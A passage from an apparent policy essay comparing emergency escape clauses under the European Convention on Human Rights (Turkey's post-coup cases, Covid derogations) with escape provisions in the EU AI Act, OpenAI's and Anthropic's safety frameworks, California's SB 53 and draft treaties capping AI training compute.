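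On 25 August 2026 the Court ruled against Turkey a third time, by 15 votes to 2. It ordered Kavala's release and declared his conviction void under the Convention, according to a press release from the European Court of Human Rights (2026). Three weeks later he was still in prison, which the Committee of Ministers "deplored" in *Kavala v. Türkiye* (2026). The committee represents the governments of the Council of Europe's members and supervises compliance with the Court's judgments. It can expel a state, but people there would then lose the right to complain to the Court about later violations.

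### Dismissals and terrorism convictions

The Court first ruled against a post-coup dismissal in December 2020. A development agency in Ankara had dismissed Hamit Pişkin in July 2016 under an emergency decree over alleged terrorist links. The judges accepted that the emergency might justify a fast procedure for removing people who had clearly taken part in the coup attempt. But they held that the derogation could not excuse the Turkish courts' failure to seriously examine Pişkin's arguments, since the decree had not stopped those courts from reviewing his dismissal.

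In November 2026, five Turkish legal scholars concluded that the mass dismissals had the effects of a punishment, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup dismissals amounted to punishment without due process, legal scholars say* (2026). If the Court agreed, Turkey would find the dismissals much harder to defend, because a state cannot suspend the rule against punishment without law, even in an emergency.

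Turkey has already lost a terrorism case on that rule. In 2017 a court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had allegedly used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The European Court's Grand Chamber ruled in September 2023 that Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt, without establishing what he knew or intended. Turkey's justice minister called the ruling "unacceptable" (Euronews, 2023).

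A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again in September 2024. The Arrested Lawyers Initiative (2025), a campaign group, complained that the court had simply restated its earlier findings. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), the Committee of Ministers welcomed examples from other cases in which Turkish courts, particularly the Court of Cassation, had properly examined whether defendants met the definition of the crime.

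The European Court applied the Yalçınkaya ruling to 2,659 more applicants in 2025. By October 2026, Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 requests to reopen their cases, but only 24 cases had ended in a final acquittal, according to government figures in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). The other cases were still before trial or appeal courts, so it is too early to say how most will end.

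In May 2026 the Grand Chamber extended this reasoning to the case of Şaban Yasak, whom a Turkish court had convicted in 2018. It found a violation of the same rule by 11 votes to 6, reversing a smaller panel's 2024 judgment, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), a statement from the ECBA, a European association of defence lawyers. The Court is still deciding the emergency's earliest cases. On 24 November 2026 it ruled that Turkey had unlawfully jailed two educators in 2017 while they were on hunger strike over their dismissals.

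The table shows the delay from the start of the measure to the first European ruling.

| Case | Measure | Delay | Remedy | Outcome in Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Altan | Detention, 2016 | 18 to 20 months | €21,500 each | Both out of prison by June 2018 |
| Kavala | Detention, 2017 | 2 years 2 months | Release | Still in prison in September 2026 |
| Pişkin | Dismissal, 2016 | 4 years 5 months | A few thousand euros | Wider problem still under supervision in June 2026 |
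| Yalçınkaya | Conviction, 2017 | 6½ years | New trial | Convicted again in 2024 |

### Why the rulings did not deter overreach

The Court examined each measure separately, which let it accept that Turkey faced an emergency and still reject measures that went too far. A government facing a genuine emergency passes any test of whether the emergency exists, however far its measures go. If the Court had applied only that test, it would have had to either tell a country that had just survived a coup attempt that it faced no emergency or approve everything the government did. Reviewing each measure also lets honest governments keep the powers they need.

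But the Court examined few measures while the emergency lasted. It ruled in favor of Alpay and Altan four months before the emergency ended, after the referendum and most of the dismissals.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the excess is worth 4 a year to the government, and that a ruling takes four years. By then the government has gained 16. If it has an even chance of losing, the penalty must exceed 32 to make the excess unprofitable. The actual penalty was usually a small payment and an order to release or retry someone. Turkey could delay carrying out the order or, as in Kavala's case, refuse to do so.

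### The case for the Court's caution

The Court had good reasons to send dismissed officials' cases back to Turkey. Its Turkish caseload had more than tripled in under a year, and a few dozen judges in Strasbourg could not establish what more than 100,000 people had done. A national body could examine personnel files and give people their jobs back. The commission did so for thousands, probably far more than the Court could have helped by itself.

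The coup attempt also made it reasonable for the Court to be cautious. Soldiers had just tried to overthrow the government, and some of their supporters may still have held public office, so the case for deferring to the government on security was unusually strong. An early confrontation might have turned Turkey against the Court altogether.

These arguments better explain why the Court did not decide every case than why it decided none of the early dismissal cases. The decrees gave no individual reasons and imposed permanent bans. Both features were visible without secret intelligence, and the Venice Commission had already criticised them within five months of the coup attempt. The Court could have ruled on them in Köksal's case and still left the new commission to decide what each person had done. Turkey might have ignored such a ruling, but it would have come while the government was still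 issuing decrees and given the commission a standard to apply from its first day.

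## Which states give notice of an emergency, and which do not

Most governments in a crisis never give notice of a derogation, though Turkey did in 2016. By September 2020, only 16 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ever derogated from the Convention, according to records collected in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wallace 2020). A government may skip the notice if it thinks the ordinary rules already allow its measures, or if it expects nobody to hold it to account.

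### The Covid-19 notices

In the spring of 2020 nearly all of Europe faced the same shock, and most governments restricted movement and gatherings in similar ways. Ten of them gave notice of derogation. The table draws on Wallace's dates, the list of suspended rights in Jovičić's *COVID-19 restrictions on human rights in the light of the case-law* (2020), and the European Court of Human Rights' record of withdrawals and renewals.

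| State | Notice registered after | First derogation ended | Articles named, including protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 1 day | 14 May 2020 | None |
| Moldova | 2 days | 15 May 2020 | 3 |
| Georgia | 2 days | Still sending notices in January 2022 | 6 |
| Armenia | 3 days | 16 September 2020 | None |
| Latvia | 4 days | 10 June 2020 | 5 |
| Albania | 7 days | 24 June 2020 | 5 |
| Estonia | 8 days | 18 May 2020 | 7 |
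| North Macedonia | 14 days | 24 June 2020 | 5 |
| Serbia | 22 days | October 2020 | None |
| San Marino | 36 days | 30 June 2020 | None |

The severity of the restrictions does not explain which states gave notice. Estonia gave notice and suspended more rights than any other state on the list, including the rights to liberty and a fair trial. Both Estonia and England banned most gatherings of more than two people, and England also ordered people to stay at home, which Estonia never did. Yet Britain gave no notice, and the minister responsible declared the English rules compatible with the Convention. One reason may be that Britain has not joined the protocol that protects freedom of movement.

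National law probably also affected which states gave notice. Latvia and Estonia have clear procedures for declaring an emergency, while Austria and Sweden do not. Turkey could restrict movement with powers it had kept from an earlier state of emergency, so it needed neither new legislation nor a derogation.

Those who opposed derogating pointed out that many Convention rights already allow restrictions to protect health. The British Parliament's human rights committee concluded that necessary and proportionate measures should not need a derogation. Supporters, including the legal scholar Alan Greene, answered that a notice of derogation marks a lockdown as exceptional. If judges approve a lockdown as an ordinary restriction, governments can cite that ruling when there is no emergency. The Convention does allow detention to stop infectious disease, but the leading case concerned an infected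 man, not millions of healthy people. Readers of Strasbourg Observers were closely divided on the question in an April 2020 poll.

Court rulings later gave governments little reason to regret either giving notice or not giving it. Romania had given notice of its derogation. In Terheş v. Romania (2021), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a politician's complaint that the country's 52-day lockdown had deprived him of his liberty, because he could leave home for a range of reasons and the authorities did not monitor him individually. The Court therefore did not need to examine the derogation.

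In March 2022 a panel of the Court ruled by 4 votes to 3 that Switzerland's ban on public events had violated a Geneva trade union association's freedom of assembly. It noted that Switzerland had given no notice of derogation and so had to meet the ordinary standard in full. But in November 2023 the Grand Chamber dismissed the case because the association had not first gone to the Swiss courts. In 2024 the Court ruled in favour of Spain, which had not derogated either, over its ban on a union's May Day protest by car.

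Spain's own Constitutional Court was stricter, holding in July 2021 by 6 votes to 5 that the government had used the wrong national procedure. The court reasoned that a general order to stay at home suspended freedom of movement rather than limiting it, and that a suspension required a stronger form of emergency, which parliament must approve in advance. Few other courts ruled against a government for choosing the lighter procedure.

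### Wars with and without notice

Ukraine, whose emergency is hardly in dispute, gave notice of a derogation in June 2015, more than a year after Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in the east. The derogation covered parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine declared martial law and extended the derogation to the whole country and to more rights. Parliament renewed martial law repeatedly, usually for 90 days at a time, and in 2024 the government shortened the list of rights it was suspending. An eight-year limit like the one for WTO safeguards would have ended the original derogation in 2023, during the war.

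Even a genuine war does not justify every measure. Ukraine's first derogation let the authorities hold terrorism suspects for up to 30 days without a judge's approval, about twice as long as the detention the European Court had rejected in Aksoy's case.

Wallace describes Ukraine as an isolated example, because Convention states have rarely derogated when they go to war. Russia fought in Chechnya in 1999 and 2000 without giving notice, perhaps because giving notice would have meant conceding that the insurgents threatened the state. In Isayeva v. Russia (2005), which concerned the bombing of a Chechen village, the European Court noted that Russia had not derogated and so judged the attack by peacetime standards.

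Britain's failure to give notice in Iraq also exposed it to liability. In 2011 the Court ruled that Britain had unlawfully detained a man there without charge, and the government went on to settle hundreds of claims. In Hassan v. United Kingdom (2014), however, the Court accepted that the laws of war could justify detaining a man captured during the invasion, even though Britain had not derogated. After that, a government fighting another state had less reason to give notice.

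### British restrictions without a derogation

After the House of Lords ruled against the detention of foreign terrorism suspects in 2004, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews, electronic tags and forced relocation. The 2005 act provided for two kinds of order. Ministers never used the stricter kind, which required a derogation.

Whether the UK needed a derogation then depended on when a curfew becomes a deprivation of liberty. The European Court had accepted curfews of 10 and 12 hours, and the House of Lords rejected one of 18 hours. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court held that a 16-hour curfew would be a deprivation of liberty only if the other conditions were unusually destructive of the life the person might otherwise have led. Milder orders replaced control orders in 2011, but the government also drafted a stricter version for emergencies and maintained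 that this version would need no derogation.

Wallace cites two legal scholars, Helen Fenwick and Gavin Phillipson, who call this a "covert derogation", and a third, Helen Duffy, who argues that judges shaped the policy and made it milder. Both accounts are plausible, since the courts did strike down the harshest orders. But the 2001 derogation lasted just over three years, and the restrictions that replaced it were still available fifteen years later. A government that relabels an emergency measure as an ordinary one no longer has to explain when the emergency will end.

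Fenwick and Fenwick (2019), in *The Role of Derogations from the ECHR*, suggest that the British defeat may have taught other governments that derogating is risky. Only two derogations were in force in 2018, despite a wave of terrorist attacks in Europe. Not every government was deterred, since France derogated after the Paris attacks of 2015. When France ended its emergency two years later, it moved many of the emergency powers into ordinary law, including house arrest and the closure of places of worship.

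### Who gives notice

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) is the main statistical study. It covers the European Convention, its American counterpart and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty with a similar clause. The researchers used the US State Department's annual human rights reports and other sources to identify emergencies, whether or not the government declared them. They found 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a treaty member faced an emergency in a given year, and compared the states that derogated with those that did not.

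Only about 20 percent derogated. The study's full model implies that being a stable democracy multiplied the odds of derogating by about 2.5, and having a court that could review the executive doubled them. Stable democracies were also more likely to specify which rights they were suspending and for how long. Aid from and trade with the United States and the EU made no clear difference, nor did the number of human rights treaties a state had joined.

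Hafner-Burton and colleagues' explanation is that governments derogate to reassure people at home. By giving notice, they assure voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, and so gain time. A government that fears neither voters nor judges gains little from this, and a notice might draw attention to repression that would otherwise stay hidden. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test the motive directly. The measure of courts also records only whether a suitable court exists, not whether it is independent.

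In Wallace's records, the 42 derogations that had ended by September 2020 lasted an average of 1,437 days, or about four years. A few very long ones raise that average, and the median in the same data is 567 days. Britain and Turkey account for 25 of the 45 derogations and 92 percent of the total days. Thirteen of Britain's seventeen concerned colonies and protectorates. Some emergencies have become entrenched, as critics say, but under the Convention this has happened mostly in these two states.

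Notices during the pandemic did not follow the earlier pattern. *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) examined daily data on 190 countries from January 2020 to February 2021, during which 23 states sent 102 notices under the ICCPR. States that had derogated before were about twice as likely to do so again. Notices became more likely as global deaths rose and the World Health Organization (WHO) issued more statements, while a country's own cases and deaths had no significant effect. Global deaths and WHO statements are the same for every country, so they can help explain when states gave notice but not which states did.

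*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry, 2024) found that states at high risk of democratic decline were more likely to derogate. Its index of that risk measures how far a government's pandemic response violated democratic standards. Governments with worse records on those standards were therefore more likely to give notice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only careful governments do so.

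### What a notice reveals about abuse

*Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) compares 139 countries between March 2020 and June 2021. It estimates that a state with an ICCPR derogation in force had an 86 to 89 percent chance of setting proper time limits on its emergency measures, compared with 66 percent for other states. The abstract also reports that states without a derogation were more likely to violate rights that no emergency can suspend, but the results show no measurable difference. The evidence that derogating states discriminated less is weak. Chaudhry and colleagues describe their findings as descriptive, not causal, so the study does not establish that giving notice restrains governments.

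Even a large difference in abuse between emergencies with notice and those without would not show that notice reduces abuse. Suppose that 100 governments face emergencies, that 60 are restrained and 40 abusive, and that giving notice changes nobody's behaviour. If 30 of the restrained governments and four of the abusive ones give notice, a researcher would find abuse in 12 percent of the emergencies with notice and 55 percent of those without, because abusive governments give notice less often.

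The same example shows how a reform could backfire. Suppose new rules require detailed reasons and outside review for every notice. Of the governments that give notice, half of the restrained ones and three of the four abusive ones then stop. Abuse among the remaining notices falls to 6 percent, which makes the official record look better, but there are still 40 abusive governments and only one of them faces review.

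Giving no notice is thus another way for a government to escape its obligations without penalty. Stricter conditions on derogation deter abuse only if a government that skips the notice is treated at least as strictly. The European Court did this in the Chechen case. It weakens the deterrent whenever it interprets the ordinary rules more generously, as it did in 2012 when it accepted that London police had not deprived people of their liberty by holding them inside a cordon for hours.

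### Proposals to reform Article 15

Wallace proposes a new protocol that would require every emergency measure to have an expiry date and every derogating state to set up an independent body to review the threat and the response. The European Court would mainly check that this national review worked properly. Notices would have to name the suspended articles and describe the measures, and a late notice would itself violate the Convention. There is a good case for that last rule, because Britain reported detention powers on the Isle of Man almost eight years after they took effect and suffered no consequences.

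An expiry date is useful only if renewal can be refused. Peru's constitution limits an emergency to 60 days but allows extensions, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues counted 264 Peruvian derogations. Renewal may have been a stronger check in Britain, where Parliament raised the limit on detaining terrorism suspects without charge to 28 days in 2006, subject to annual review. The limit had returned to 14 days by 2012. Ukraine's experience suggests that the number of renewals should not be capped, though each could require stronger reasons than the last.

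Other scholars have suggested faster international review. Ronald MacDonald and Brendan Mangan proposed letting governments ask the European Court for an advisory opinion before adopting emergency measures. Mangan wanted the opinion to be confidential and non-binding. Wallace doubts that governments in a hurry would ask, and warns that measures may look reasonable on paper but be abusive in practice. Victims might then hesitate to sue over measures that the Court had already approved.

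A standing body that reviewed measures after they took effect would avoid that problem, but it would have to work quickly. Seven of the ten Covid-19 derogations in the table ended within four months, while the Venice Commission needed five months to assess Turkey's decrees. The body could start with published laws and give a provisional view within weeks, leaving individual cases to the courts.

It should also be able to act without a notice, or governments could avoid it by not giving one. That would be feasible for lockdowns, curfews and detention laws, which governments publish, but secret detention would be much harder to detect. The Convention already contains a possible trigger in Article 52, which lets the Secretary General ask any member to explain how its law complies. The Secretary General used it over Chechnya in 1999, but Russia gave evasive answers, so there also needs to be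 a consequence for failing to answer.

Courts could deny any extra latitude for an emergency to a government that gave no notice of it. This would give governments more reason to give notice without making notice more burdensome. The risk is that cautious governments would then give notice of every minor restriction as insurance, a practice that Fenwick and Fenwick oppose, and it would be even harder to tell from the notices which emergencies were serious.

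Any of these changes to Article 15 would need a new protocol, which binds only the states that ratify it. If the protocol took effect before every member had ratified it, the governments least likely to abuse an emergency would probably be the first to accept the stricter rules.

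## Escape clauses in AI law and company safety commitments

The EU's AI Act lets a national authority permit a high-risk AI system before its provider has completed the safety check the act normally requires. Other member states and the European Commission then have 15 days to object, whereas a challenge to an emergency derogation at the European Court of Human Rights usually takes years. Some AI companies have written escape clauses into their own safety commitments, but each company decides for itself whether it may use them. California requires the largest developers to publish their reasons for changing their safety frameworks, but nobody has to approve those reasons.

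### Article 46 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

*Article 46* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, authorise a specific AI system within its own country before the provider has completed the conformity assessment. The authority must receive a "duly justified request" and have "exceptional reasons" of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation lasts for "a limited period" while the provider completes the assessment,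 but the clause sets no maximum length.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act postpones the conformity assessment but keeps the requirements. Before allowing the postponement, the authority must conclude that the system meets them, which is odd because the unfinished assessment is meant to determine whether it does. In an emergency, the authority would probably have to rely on the provider's own documents.

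The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each authorisation. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission considers the authorisation unlawful or doubts that the system meets the requirements, the Commission consults the state concerned, hears the companies involved and decides. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

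A single objection forces the Commission to decide, whereas the WTO's balance-of-payments committee works by consensus. But other governments may have little reason to object. An authorisation from Portugal lets a system operate only in Portugal, and states rarely bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights over how another state treats its own residents. Competing providers that waited for their own assessments might press their governments to object. The clause sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the authorisation while the decision is pending, so a system needed for a few weeks could finish its work before the Commission decides.

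In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can also start using a system without authorisation for exceptional reasons of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must then request authorisation without undue delay, during or after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

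This is stricter than WTO remedies, which apply only to the future, but it merely takes back the gain. As with a false safeguard claim, that is too little to deter a police force that has some chance of approval. The force may not even lose the whole gain, because officers who delete a face recognition match still know who the suspect is. The notice to other governments can also leave out sensitive operational data from law enforcement, so the reviewers may know least about the cases in which police acted first.

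Some agencies can avoid Article 46 because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agency that can describe its use that way needs no assessment or authorisation and faces no 15-day review. The United States similarly avoided the safeguard rules for its metal tariffs by citing national security.

### An exception to rules that do not yet apply

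Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act a few days earlier but left the text of Article 46 unchanged. The regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, set their requirements and bind their providers, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement does not appear to cover Article 46, which is in a different section of the same chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows.

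For now, there are almost no obligations that the Article 46 exception could excuse anyone from. Nobody has had much reason to invoke it, so a lack of invocations so far would not show that it deters abuse. Outsiders may not hear about later invocations either, because the article requires notice to governments but not to the public.

Even after 2027, many providers will not need the exception. For most uses on the high-risk list, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. Providers of AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, have to use the exceptions in the laws for those products. Systems already on the market when the rules begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A police force that buys an existing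 face recognition system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without a conformity assessment, even if there is no emergency.

The amendment also made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of certain systems, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models. Article 46 still mentions only market surveillance authorities, so it is unclear who would authorise such a system in an emergency. If the AI Office authorised it, the Commission would be reviewing a decision by its own staff.

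### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to certain safeguards once their models become dangerous enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

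OpenAI may lower these safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may then go ahead only if:

- it judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

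When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it described the trigger as a rival's release of a high-risk system. The framework's wording also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, which would be much harder to confirm because companies reveal little about their unreleased models.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected system would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, OpenAI's refusal to help protects few people. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

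The main danger is what the framework calls a "race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI tries to avoid one by keeping its safeguards above the rival's, but this ties its minimum to the least careful company, so if the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI's minimum falls too.

The test of overall risk has a similar weakness, because it covers only one company at a time. Suppose a rival's system creates a 10 percent chance of severe harm each year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. OpenAI could plausibly say that this is not a meaningful increase. If four other companies made the same argument for the same increase, the five together would add 2.5 points, a quarter of the original risk, even though each had passed the test.

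OpenAI judges all of these conditions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No outside body establishes the facts, whereas the IMF did so in India's case. The clause has no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. Perhaps no rival has met the conditions, but OpenAI may have an easier way to get the same result. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because dangerous systems are already available, without formally invoking the rival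 clause or meeting its conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still notice.

### Rewriting the framework in 2026

OpenAI can also change the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach.

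The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it had left the safeguards for that level to be written later. That makes it less suspicious for the company to rewrite the rule just as it begins to bind.

OpenAI also seems to have become stricter in practice. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including isolated test environments during research and close monitoring once staff begin to use the model.

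OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify such practices, so the 2025 framework, including the rival clause, appears to remain in force. Its replacement will show whether OpenAI keeps the duty to halt at the Critical level or adopts something easier to meet.

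### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A 2024 revision contained an escape clause allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

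In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. Time magazine reported that Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

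Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine that he liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is serious, but its old rival clause already covered much of the problem by allowing it to lower its safeguards if a careless competitor had passed a threshold. Dropping the commitment also freed Anthropic to continue when it could not show that a competitor was careless, or when its competitors were reasonably careful but fast. A promise to pause matters most in those cases, because keeping it is expensive and the company has no obvious excuse for breaking it.

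Withdrawing a promise openly still has some value if Anthropic would not have kept it, because governments and competitors can then plan around what the company is likely to do. Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it chooses. But it ended the commitment instead of suspending it, so it made no claim of an emergency that others could check and set no date for the commitment to return.

### California's duty to explain changes

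California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

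The law sets no standard for the justification and does not require an official to approve it. A developer can make the change first and explain it later. The duty resembles a notice of derogation under the European Convention in this respect, but no court later decides whether the change was necessary. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered.

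SB 53 probably does more to discourage secret escape. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, so a company that quietly lowered its safeguards while claiming to comply would take a legal risk. The company could avoid that risk by announcing the change and giving a reason.

The duty also covers less than it might seem. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the document it designates under the California law, OpenAI promises to publish the justification for any material update within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the rival clause and the duty to halt at the Critical level, is a separate document that sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. OpenAI could therefore probably change either provision without having to justify the change under California law, unless it also affected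 the practices described in the governance framework. Anthropic also keeps its California compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law may not have required the company to justify dropping its commitment to pause, although it did give reasons.

The governance framework that California requires OpenAI to follow restricts how the company could use its rival clause. The framework contains no such clause, and it rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It also covers much smaller disasters, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Weaker safeguards might leave the risk of thousands of deaths almost unchanged but make an attack that kills 60 people more likely. OpenAI could then satisfy its rival clause and still break the framework. But OpenAI also decides which risks are acceptable,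 so it would have considerable room to argue that it had complied with both.

### Who judges and what escape costs

| Provision | Who judges | Evidence owed | Cost of escape | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, normal route | National authority, then the Commission if there is an objection | Exceptional reasons, and a finding that the system meets the requirements | No payment; the provider must still complete the assessment | After a limited period with no fixed maximum |
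| Article 46, urgent route | The same bodies, possibly after use has begun | Exceptional security reasons or an imminent threat | Loss of the results if the authority refuses | Immediately after a refusal |
| OpenAI's rival clause | OpenAI | Confirmation of the rival's conduct, and support for the claim that OpenAI remains safer | Public acknowledgement | No end date |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitments | Anthropic | None under the policy | Public criticism | No date for restoring them |
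| Changing a framework under SB 53 | The developer | A published justification | No charge for the change; up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to publish | No end date |

None of these provisions compensates the people who bear the added risk. In trade, the harmed party is another government, which can respond by raising its own tariffs, but the added risk from AI falls mostly on the public, which has made no concession it could withdraw.

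The rival clauses resemble rebalancing in that a company lowers its own safeguards after another fails to maintain comparable ones. But a European duty on Florida oranges hurt American growers, who could complain to their president. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards, the rival loses little and may even welcome a competitor that no longer looks much safer. The threat therefore gives the rival little reason to improve, and the public faces the risk from both companies.

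## Escape from a treaty limiting advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how large an AI model a state or company may train. Two recent proposals for such a limit would let a state leave after giving notice, but neither would let it suspend the limit in an emergency. A state that urgently wanted a larger model would have to get special permission, withdraw or cheat.

### What the drafts say about exit

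*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full agreement with commentary, written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the agreement on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in July and repeated that the political will for it did not yet exist.

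The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the computation that produces a model. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. States must also put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

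An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a director-general does the daily work. The draft's articles on training, disputes, revision and withdrawal contain no emergency suspension, though two powers come close:

- The technical body may authorise runs above the cap for activities the director-general considers safe, such as safety tests or medical technology. This depends on the purpose of the model, not on an emergency.
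- The director-general may change the cap at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The second power is presumably meant for lowering the cap, but the wording does not rule out raising it. Either Council member can veto what the technical body does.

A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later appears to be developing superintelligence, other states may take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyber sabotage to military strikes. They publish their reasons when they act or as soon as security allows, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

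The weak point is the Council's consensus rule, under which the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement, much as India could withhold its consent in the balance-of-payments committee. If either country withdrew, the plan for handing over its chips would also seem to need that country's approval. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification.

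*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how a similar cap should end. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which larger runs would be safe. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

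| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Reasons | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | None | The treaty ends for every party |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | A statement of the extraordinary events | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months | A statement of the extraordinary events | A state in an armed conflict stays bound until it ends |
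| Scher and colleagues' draft | Twelve months | The state decides that extraordinary events have occurred | It gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
| Finke's proposal | Four months | Extraordinary events | None specified |

The two AI proposals differ on notice because they protect different parties. Scher and colleagues want the notice period to allow time to make the departing state harmless. Finke wants to protect a party that sees an outsider catching up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gives four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

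*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft of a worldwide moratorium on training above a compute threshold. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* would instead give a monopoly to one international project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat.

### Official talks and the Council of Europe convention

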